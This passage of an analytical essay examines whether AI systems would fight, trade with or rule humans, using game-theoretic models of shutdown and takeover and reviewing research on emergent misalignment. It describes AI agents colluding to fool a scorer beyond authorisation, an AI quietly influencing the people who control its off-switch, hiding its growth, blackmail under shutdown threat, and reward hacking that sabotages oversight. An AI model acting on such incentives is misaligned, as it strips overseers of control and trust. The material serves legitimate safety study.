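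The agents also got in each other's way. One asked everyone to hold off, then found that another had changed its work, and wondered whether that agent was reckless or malicious. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an order. Copies can come into conflict this way even when they have the same goals, because they can't tell what the others are doing or who they are.

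Similar agents can also move together quickly, according to METR's figures. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. The share taking part was about 20 per cent until one agent made a breakthrough, and then climbed within hours. This is much closer to the linked case than to a thousand independent decisions, although the agents were also reading the same news. But the link wasn't perfect, since at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiment never joined the board.

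The agents knew that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and nearly all of them carried on. They were loyal to each other but not to the company running them. For a human who commands an AI workforce, this is worse than having a single traitor, because copies that trust each other are better at disobeying.

An AI that commanded its own copies might do better, since they could see it as one of them. One agent in the incident handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others followed its orders although it had no way to punish them. But they shared its goal of fooling the scorer, and one agent's success would have helped the rest. An original seeking power only for itself couldn't count on such obedience, because its success would leave its copies with nothing.

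## Whether peace with humans would be cheaper than conflict

An AI with loyal copies to do all its work does not need human labour, but humans may still be a threat to it. They could switch it off, compete with it for land and energy, or build a rival AI. Each of these gives the AI a reason to take away people's power, even if it has no feelings about them.

Having many copies of itself would give an AI good protection against being switched off, because people would have to find every one. An army of copies would also win most disputes over land. But people who could never defeat the AI themselves might create a rival AI that could, since the rival might be just as clever and could copy itself too. This danger is greatest early on, because a newcomer with one data centre would find it very hard to catch up with an AI that already runs millions of machines.

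### Ruling, disarming or killing

An AI that only wants to protect itself needs to stop people from doing a few dangerous things. It could do this by killing, disarming or ruling them.

If an AI killed everyone, humans could never threaten it again, but it would lose whatever they still did for it. Killing only some people would be worse for the AI than killing none. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from many more people. So whichever side attacks has reason to make sure the other can never recover.

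An AI could disarm people by taking over weapons, chip factories and large data centres and leaving everything else alone. People would have less reason to fight to the death and could go on working, but they could also rebuild. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and Germany rearmed in the 1930s when nobody enforced the limit. The AI would have to keep inspecting people's factories for as long as they could build a rival. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the "costs of peace" among four reasons why rational opponents might fight, and these inspections would be an example. They would probably be a small burden, though, for an AI that could use its copies as inspectors.

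An AI could also stop people from rearming by ruling every part of their lives, but that would take more work than its safety requires. What people ate or whom they married wouldn't affect its safety. It would want to enforce a short list of rules, such as a ban on building AI, which would still be domination but a much narrower kind than slavery.

The AI might also be able to make a deal.

### What a war is worth

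The political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why wars happen at all. War costs both sides something, so both would do better to agree on the likely result beforehand and skip the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon treats war as a gamble for a prize:

value of fighting = chance of winning × prize − cost of fighting

Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over something worth 100. If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 20 by fighting, win or lose, then fighting is worth 40 to it on average. An even split is worth 50, so it keeps the peace. If its chance of winning rises to 99 per cent and that loss falls to 1, fighting is worth 98, and it would rather fight than accept half.

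But the AI would still prefer some deals to fighting. In the first case, if humans would also lose 20 by fighting, war is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to them, and both sides would prefer any split that gives the AI between 40 and 80. In the second case, humans would lose more by fighting than they could expect to win. A deal that gave the AI 98.5 and humans 1.5 would be better than war for both sides. Fearon proves that such deals always exist if fighting causes losses, the prize is divisible, both sides agree on the odds and neither likes taking risks.

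Even an AI that is certain to win a war can therefore do better by making peace. Suppose it would win all of the Sun's energy but lose a billionth of it by fighting. The AI would do better to let people keep any amount smaller than that, and a billionth is about twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth. But a deal that gives the AI 98.5 per cent of everything could disempower people as thoroughly as losing a war.

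### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Fearon mainly asks why opponents miss deals that both would prefer to fighting. One reason is that they disagree about who would win and can't settle the matter by talking. If each side is sure it would win a prize worth 100 and lose 20 in the fighting, each will hold out for at least 80, and no split of the prize can give both that much.

His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese knew much more about both armies, but they had no good way to correct Russia's mistake. Russia had no reason to believe their boasts, and explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI would be in a similar position. If it proved that it could escape or take over, people would fix the weakness it had revealed or shut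 it down.

Fearon also considers whether a prize that opponents can't divide, such as a throne, could prevent a settlement. Control of an off-switch looks like such a prize, because people either can turn the AI off or can't. Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often the real obstacle, since one side can usually offer the other something else in return. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts.

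A more serious obstacle is that neither side may be able to trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can rely on a promise. Let p₁ be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks first and p₂ its chance if humans do. With the costs of war written as shares of the prize, no peaceful split is safe from a surprise attack if

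p₁ − p₂ > cost to the AI + cost to humans

For example, if the total at stake were 100, the AI might win it 90 per cent of the time by striking first and 30 per cent of the time if humans struck first. If each side would also lose 20 by fighting, the AI would want at least 70 not to attack and humans would want at least 50. Together that is 120, more than the 100 there is to divide.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first gave a huge advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Humans and an AI could have a stronger reason to hurry. Humans may be able to shut down an AI in a few minutes if it runs in one building, but this may be impossible once it has copied itself around the world.

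### Reasons for humans to strike first

Deals are hardest to keep when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose a prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war gets it for all the remaining years. This year the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 200 by fighting. From next year the AI will have a 99 per cent chance, and would lose only 1 per cent of the prize's remaining value by fighting.

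An even split for ten years would give each side 500. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 200 = 400 to the AI and 0.4 × 1,000 − 200 = 200 to humans, so both would prefer the split. But from next year on, the AI will be able to demand at least 98 of every 100. Even if it gave humans the whole prize this year, they could expect no more than 100 + 9 × 2 = 118 in total. That is less than the 200 they can expect from fighting now, so they should attack now.

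The AI would gladly promise humans half of everything, and it might mean it, but it can't prove that it will keep the promise once it no longer has to. Fearon thinks this problem is more common than the one the gunslingers face. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

An AI that understood this would have reason to hide how fast it was growing, or to attack before humans did. Humans might hesitate to attack, though, because shutting down an AI means giving up everything it does for them. In the example, humans fight a war over a prize, but their choice may be more like a company's decision about whether to scrap its best product.

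### When confrontation pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by removing the risk of shutdown. The AI earns a reward r at each step while it is running. At each step, people shut it down with probability p, after which it earns nothing. It values a reward one step in the future at γ times the same reward now, where γ is less than 1. It can give up a one-time amount of reward, C, to take control from humans, and then nobody can shut it down.

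value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of confronting = γr / (1 − γ) − C

If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, cooperating is worth about 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C. The AI gains by confronting people if it costs less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps of reward. The result depends heavily on how much the AI cares about the future:

| Value of a reward one step later (γ) | Chance of shutdown per step (p) | Most the AI would pay to take control |
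|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 steps of reward |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 steps of reward |
| 0.5 | 50% | Nothing; it loses even if taking control is free |

Saklakov then models this as a game in which humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting humans who trusted it, humans do better to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this may as well fight. Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by fighting.

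Much of this follows from the model's assumptions that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI earns just as much without humans as with them. If a takeover instead succeeded with probability q and failure left the AI with nothing, confrontation would be worth 99q − C in the example, where C is the AI's losses from fighting. Even if C were zero, the AI would need a better than 51 per cent chance of winning to prefer confrontation. If takeover were certain but the AI would lose half its reward without humans, confrontation would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than cooperation.

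Saklakov's theorem that an aligned AI never confronts humans is true by definition, because the model treats an aligned AI as one that faces a prohibitive penalty for confrontation. Saklakov also overstates Turner's result by claiming that almost all goals favour avoiding shutdown. In the earlier example with four outcomes, one goal in four favoured shutdown.

The result depends most on the assumption that the risk of shutdown, p, stays the same whatever humans choose. Humans who trusted the AI would leave it running, so p should fall to zero. Cooperating would then be worth 100 and confronting at most 99, because the AI earns no reward during the step it spends taking over. Even a completely selfish AI would prefer peace, and trust could be stable after all. But humans have the same difficulty as the AI in Fearon's model. They can't easily prove that they will never use the switch, and giving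 it up without knowing what the AI wanted would be very risky.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, agree with the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig that trying to keep a powerful AI under control might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. As long as each side can hurt the other, both may feel driven to compete or even go to war. Mossakowski and Grass would gradually reduce human control as an AI matures, the way parents do with a child. This would give the AI less to fear but leave people less protected if the AI turned out badly.

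More AIs could make peace harder to keep. Saklakov suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might move against humans first to get ahead of the other. It might seize human factories and computers just to keep them from its rival, much as the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment locked away a ramp they had no use for. Saklakov also conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from taking power could draw all the others into a conflict.

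### Controlling the people who hold the switch

An AI can make shutdown less likely without a war. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) compares four ways to deal with humans' power to stop it. The AI could comply and accept the risk, make itself too useful to switch off, influence people so that they don't want to stop it, or take away their ability to.

Clark measures each option against compliance. In simplified form,

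gain = (chance of success × risk removed) − cost − (chance of provoking humans × extra harm if they respond)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humans will stop the AI, and that it would lose 80 units of value if they did. Its expected loss is 8 units. Wiping out humanity would remove that risk, but if the AI also lost electricity, hardware and repairs worth 30 units, it would end up 22 units worse off, even if winning took no effort.

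Only a few people usually control the switch, however, and the AI could influence them while everyone else went on working. Suppose the AI loses 1 by trying to win them over, with an 80 per cent chance of reducing the risk it already faces from 8 to 2. There is also a 2 per cent chance that they find out and respond in a way that raises its loss to 90, which is 82 more than the existing risk. The expected gain is 4.8 − 1 − 1.64, or about 2.2. If the chance of their finding out were 5 per cent, the AI would expect to lose 0.3. In this invented example, whether the AI expects to gain depends heavily on how likely people are to notice.

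Clark argues that even an AI that sincerely wanted people to flourish could have this incentive. Killing everyone would defeat its purpose, but it might take control away from people for their own good. Suppose 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion can switch it off. If the AI adds up everyone's welfare, ruining all 8,000 lives would lower the total by only a millionth, and it would do so if it expected to raise the total by more than that. People would be healthy and well fed, and they might still have an off-switch, but nobody could ever use it.

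This is the clearest route from the safety motive to domination, because the AI needs people to be alive, whether or not they are free. This route depends on what the AI counts as welfare. If it counts living under a power people can't hold to account as bad for everyone, then domination harms all 8 billion people, not only the 8,000 who hold the switch.

Clark also assumes that the AI sees no benefit in human oversight. An AI that expected people to catch its mistakes would have a reason to accept their oversight. Clark admits that under these conditions, the claim that human oversight makes an AI's goal harder to achieve is "nearly analytic", or true almost by definition. Whether the AI would act on that claim depends on downsides and probabilities that nobody knows.

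An AI can also make shutdown less likely by behaving well where people can see it. If people already had little desire to shut it down, the AI would gain little by manipulating them and would risk losing their trust.

### Trade instead of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein want to change the law so that both sides have more to gain from peace. They are mainly concerned with misaligned AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humans but can't be sure of it. They think current law would trap such an AI and humans in a prisoner's dilemma:

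| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and for humans it includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. As with the two copies and their factories, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

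They expect it because an AI is its owner's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The company gets all the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects the company to shut it down or change its goals.

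Whether a legal right not to be deleted would prevent conflict depends on the exact payoffs. Salib and Goldstein imagine that under such a law humans exploit the AI instead of destroying it. If obeying is worth 1,500 to the AI and rebelling only 1,000, it obeys, and humans get 3,500. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey. They would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also know that humans might later take the right away.

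Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then sell people a cure for cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Ordinary courts could enforce billions of small deals between AIs and humans, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Each small deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and war would end all future deals.

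In their table, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner if trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. If it added 2,500, for example, peace would be worth 5,500 to each. But fear could still start a war, because a side that expected an attack would get 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing.

Fearon argues that repeated dealings can't keep the peace between his gunslingers, because a dead man can't punish the one who shot him. Trade could still keep the peace, but only if the gains from it were large enough to make attacking unprofitable even without the threat of revenge.

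Property would also give the AI something to lose. A court can't fine an AI that owns nothing, but it could take money or computing power from one that had earned them. Salib and Goldstein therefore see these rights as the basis for imposing legal duties on AIs.

### Once the AI is far stronger

One objection is that an AI might respect people's rights only until it was strong enough to ignore them. It could even use its earnings to buy chips and robots until it no longer needed to trade with anyone and could ignore court judgments.

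Salib and Goldstein partly accept this. They say that a very powerful AI might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them, and that law could do little about it. But they expect moderately powerful systems to be the most common in the short and medium term. They think such an AI would keep the peace only while it expected to gain from trade, so their argument doesn't rely on it keeping a promise. The gains could last a long time, they think, because humans might keep a comparative advantage at some tasks. An AI could also use its rights to gain power, but they expect the incentive to trade to outweigh this danger wherever the rights make a difference.

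This reply is weakest for an AI with many copies of itself. In the earlier example of the cook and her field, such an AI stood to gain far more by taking her land than by trading with her.

Leaving aside scruples and any pleasure in ruling, peace is cheaper for the AI if

T + K > H + D

where T is what it gains from trading with people, K is what a war would cost it, H is the value of what they hold, and D is the danger of leaving them as they are. Suppose people own half of a world worth 6,000, they are no threat, and the AI could take their half without loss. Trade would then have to be worth more than 3,000 to it, as much as everything people own. If they owned only 1 per cent of the world, trade worth more than 60 would be enough. People who hold little are therefore cheaper to leave alone, which is some comfort if AI creates most of its wealth itself.

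An AI that feared people but valued their work would have reason to disarm them and go on trading, because disarming them would reduce the danger they posed without sacrificing much of the gains from trade. As the AI grew stronger, it would probably gain less from trade, lose less in a war, and face less danger from people or any rival they might build. If that danger disappeared, the AI would have no safety reason left to rule, disarm or kill anyone. But it might still want people's land, and by then the prospect of losing trade or fighting a war would do little to deter it from taking it.

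## What motives present AI systems show

Whether an AI would fight humans, trade with them or rule them depends on what it wants. People could once only reason about this in the abstract, but researchers can now put language models in situations where a wish to harm or control people might show. The results are hard to interpret because a model that has learned from millions of stories can sound like a tyrant without wanting power over anyone.

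### Does a model have one goal?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei criticises the argument that a powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has seen a lot of evidence about how models behave, but he also has a commercial interest in the answer.

In the version he criticises, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model might learn that power is generally worth having, or it might learn to reason about each task in a way that leads it to seek power. It would then treat the real world as another task and seek power there too.

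Amodei thinks people who make this argument mistake a vague story about incentives for a proof. In his view, the argument assumes that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and will do whatever best achieves it. He says models learn a huge range of humanlike motives, or personas, from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to do a job, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. For example, a model that learned bookkeeping from honest bookkeepers might never consider whether fraud would raise profits.

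Amodei still thinks the danger is real, because personas can go wrong in many ways. A model might read stories about AI rebelling and expect to rebel itself. It might decide that humans deserve to die for what they do to animals, or that it is playing a video game where it has to eliminate the other players. These would lead it to kill people, not to rule them. But he also suggests that a model could simply have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than what the masterminds are trying to achieve. This is Hobbes's love of conquest, which the model would get from text instead of evolution.

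Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the remark about a single goal a strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that people talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because it makes the example simpler. An AI could just as well value an outcome at

2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant mechanical clocks + ...

with a hundred more terms, and it would behave in the same dangerous way. Mowshowitz adds that power is especially useful to an agent that isn't sure what it will ultimately want, and that an agent guided by virtues or rules would also see reasons to become more powerful.

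Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference by itself. But the AI he describes still gives every outcome a value and picks the plan that scores highest, and Amodei doubts that assumption too. A person can want a hundred things without ever thinking of robbery as a way to get them. A model that learned its habits from such people might not think of it either.

Mowshowitz expects this to change as AI improves. He thinks humanlike complexity helps cope with limited ability, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over it" and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. The comparison with people only partly supports him, because mastering chess makes someone calculate more coldly during a game but doesn't make them more ruthless in the rest of their life.

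### The assistant as a character

A language model first learns to predict human text, in a stage called *pre-training*. In *post-training*, its developers reward the kind of answers they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and that people talk to this character when they use a chatbot. On this view, the model is like an author, and the Assistant is someone in its story.

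Marks and colleagues predict what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of person would behave that way. A person who secretly puts security flaws in other people's software is probably malicious, so a model trained to do this should become more malicious in general. If the user asked for the flaws, the same code is only evidence of following instructions, so the model shouldn't change much. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

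If this account is right, dangerous behaviour in AI should come from familiar traits, such as the "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment" that Marks and colleagues list. That would undermine the reassurance that Pinker, Zador and LeCun drew from evolution, because a machine that never evolved a wish to dominate could still copy one from the writing of a species that did. Marks and colleagues also suggest that if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work without its consent, the model might portray it as vengeful.

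A model can readily take on a villain's goal. In one test, someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a partial sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model finished it by saying that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are the standard example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably gave the Assistant character the secret goal that an AI in a story would have.

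*what secret goals does claude think it has*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the same test, includes answers about summoning the Elder Gods and turning as much as possible into cheese. Another 14 per cent were benevolent, though some of those involved seeking power. One reader thought Claude was role-playing, and another pointed out that a model with no secret goal would have to make one up. The test is therefore good evidence that models imitate stories about AI, but very poor evidence that they have hidden plans.

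Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant explains everything a model does. On one view, the underlying model has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. On another, it has no aims and just runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program. If the first view is right, the Assistant could be kind and modest while the system as a whole had quite different aims.

### Bad code and talk of slavery

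In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the closest thing in the literature to an AI that seeks to dominate humans. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a small amount of extra specialised training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called *emergent misalignment*.

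*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that when Betley and colleagues ran a control that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The effect therefore depends on what the code implies about whoever is writing it, and not only on its flaws, as the persona account predicts.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it examples. Because a reward carries very little information, they suggest that the model already had some representation of a bad character, which the reward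 only had to reinforce. Some of their reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four smaller models that anyone can download. They trained each one on subtly harmful advice or, as a control, on good advice about the same subject. They then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and had another AI model judge the 240 answers:

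| Model | Misaligned after bad medical advice | After bad legal advice | After bad security advice | After good advice on any subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% | At most 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% | At most 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% | At most 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% | 0% |

The good advice caused almost no misalignment, since a rate of 0.4 per cent is one answer in 240. Even the worst model gave misaligned answers only about a third of the time.

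These rates also don't measure how often a model wants to rule. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intention to harm or control humans, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, which counts as misaligned but has nothing to do with domination. An answer that merely says the model would like more power doesn't count. Only about one in nine of the test questions concerns power, and one of these asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, which gives it power in advance.

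The models' responses depend on their training. Wang and colleagues noticed that those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

Both groups then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity into *features*. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme or style, and researchers can turn one up or down to see how the model's answers change. Wang and colleagues found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. The one that most strongly controls misalignment responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. When they turned it up, the ordinary model talked like a comically evil villain. Several of the next strongest features respond to sarcasm, so some of the misaligned answers may be closer to bad jokes than to threats.

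Vetter and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that they labelled "megalomaniacal declarations". When they turned it up, the model produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Turning it down in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 cut the rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. Turning up randomly chosen features almost never made a model misaligned. Most of the features that did have this effect involved the pursuit of power and control.

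The experiment shows that a machine can express a wish to rule for its own sake, but not that any machine has such a wish.

### A goal or a role?

A model that says it wants power may only be playing a role, like an actor playing Macbeth. To show that it has this goal, researchers would want to see it work towards power in different tasks, try another way when the first one fails, and resist losing the goal. Most experiments on emergent misalignment only ask the model questions.

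The effect is easy to remove, which suggests that the model was playing a role. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice had nothing to do with code. However, the model had no way to refuse the retraining, so the result shows that the change was shallow, but not whether the model would have tried to keep it.

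Good behaviour also spreads from narrow training. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and taught it to deal safely with harassment and illegal requests. It then did better on kinds of safety question that they had kept out of its training. A few narrow lessons can make a model sound like a tyrant or a decent person, and we can infer little about its lasting aims from either result.

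A model with a stable, malicious character should also give a consistent account of itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad example. They asked each version 350 questions, and also had it choose whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one:

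| Training data | How often it identified with the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer in the worst of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | Never | 65% |
| Bad security advice | Never | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | Never | 92% |

All the versions gave harmful answers, but half identified with a misaligned AI, while the other half identified with the aligned AI every time. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code version one of its own answers next to an alternative, it recognised 97 per cent of its harmless answers as its own but only 14 per cent of its very harmful ones.

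A model that calls itself aligned may still have a harmful goal, just as a tyrant may sincerely believe he is good. But a tyrant would normally recognise his own orders, and a model that disowns its worst answers doesn't seem to have one settled character. The talk of enslaving humans came from this kind of training. The result also makes it less reassuring that models can explain why a bad goal would be a mistake, as Thorstad points out, since this model could apparently tell good answers from bad ones and gave the bad ones anyway.

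Other work suggests that emergent misalignment is more than acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines the direction in a model's internal activity that separates statements it treats as true from ones it treats as false. Training a model to play an ordinary character turned this direction by only about 14 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.97), while emergent misalignment turned it by about 55 degrees (about 0.58). Extra training didn't explain the difference. On this account, role-play only selects a persona, while emergent misalignment "partially reshapes a worldview". A model whose worldview has changed in this way does not necessarily plan to dominate humans.

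Researchers also disagree about what happens to the model's characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds that four unrelated kinds of bad training all draw on one small set of directions in the model's activity, which existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without that training produced it. This suggests that a harmful character was already present in the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the model's handling of characters also breaks down, which suggests something more like confusion than only a switch to a darker character.

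Whether an AI wants conquest or is only playing a conqueror may not matter much to the people affected, because a model playing that role with access to real computers still sends real commands. The difference matters more for how long the danger would last. Someone who wants to rule will keep trying for years, whereas a model playing a ruler may stop as soon as the conversation changes.

### Does writing about bad AI make AI worse?

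If models learn their motives from text, stories about AI conquering the world might help produce AI that tries to do so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this by training several language models that differed only in their training text about AI. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

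Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most mentions of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AI behaving badly, and the other's described it behaving well. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one that would help with many different goals. The bad option might let an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources, for example. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

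The invented documents covered the scenarios that came from articles but not those that came from textbooks:

| What the model had read about AI | Chose the bad option (article scenarios) | Chose the bad option (textbook scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

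Training on stories of bad AI made surprisingly little difference. The model was trained on nearly 2,800 documents about AI choosing badly for each article scenario, yet it chose the bad option only 6 percentage points more often on those scenarios and no more often on the textbook ones. This may be because ordinary text already contains so much about bad AI that more of it adds little. The model trained on almost no text about AI better shows how much ordinary text matters. It chose the bad option 14 points less often on one set of scenarios and 18 points less often on the other.

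A model picking at random between the two options would choose the bad one half the time. The scores of 45 and 51 per cent are close to that, so they may partly reflect small models that had no strong preference. The score of 9 per cent is much harder to explain this way.

These results come from models that had only been pre-trained. After post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of good AI still chose the bad option far less often than the one trained on ordinary text (9 per cent of the time versus 34 per cent). But the model trained on stories of bad AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Other ways of adding the bad stories did cause a lasting increase in bad choices, so the experiment partly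 supports Marks and colleagues, who cite it as showing that such stories make the finished assistant worse.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on these pages didn't reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model wrote from the same content did. They can't say whether the format or the AI-written style made the difference. In either case, training on stories about domination doesn't seem to be enough to make a model seek to dominate.

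### Threatened with shutdown

Researchers have threatened models with shutdown to see whether they seek their own safety. Amodei describes one such experiment, which Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. When Claude learned that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major AI companies often did the same.

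Blackmail is a form of what Bales calls power-over, so the model's use of it comes closer to domination than any speech about slavery. It is also a small version of Clark's case of an AI that tries to influence the people who can switch it off. But the model was trying to get one thing from a handful of people, and it had no obvious reason to keep giving them orders once the threat was gone.

At least three motives could lead to the same blackmail. The model might care about its own survival, in which case it would resist any shutdown. It might want to finish its work, like Omohundro's chess robot, and would then accept a shutdown once the work was done. Or it might be continuing a familiar story in which a threatened machine fights back, and its behavior would then depend on how closely the situation resembled such a story.

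The strongest criticism of these experiments is that they entrap the model. Researchers build an unrealistic situation in which bad behaviour is the logical next step, then present the result as surprising. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps, which developers may notice only afterwards. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't settle what they show about motive. If a situation would push most models into blackmail, the blackmail is better evidence about the situation than about any model's general motives.

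Artificial tests can also make a model look better than it is. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, the model behaved worse. A newer model that never blackmails anyone might have better motives, or it might only be better at spotting tests. The 2026 experiments by Potter and colleagues suggest that the tendency to self-preservation hasn't disappeared.

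Amodei also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions, because it believed that it should oppose evil people. It acted from a moral motive combined with a false belief, rather than for gain, safety or love of power. An AI that came to believe humanity in general was evil might think it had a duty to take control, and would not want to be talked out of it.

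### Cheating for a score

Many of the worst things models have done in training and testing were attempts to get a high score. Getting one without doing what the task was meant to test is called *reward hacking*. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. On their main test, it gave no misaligned answers, such as ones about harming or controlling people. But it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. A model can therefore undermine the people who check its work without wanting to dominate humans.

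Amodei says that Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, Claude concluded that it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. The experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks, so the objection that researchers entrapped the model is weaker here. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds that standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary chats but not when it carried out tasks on its own.

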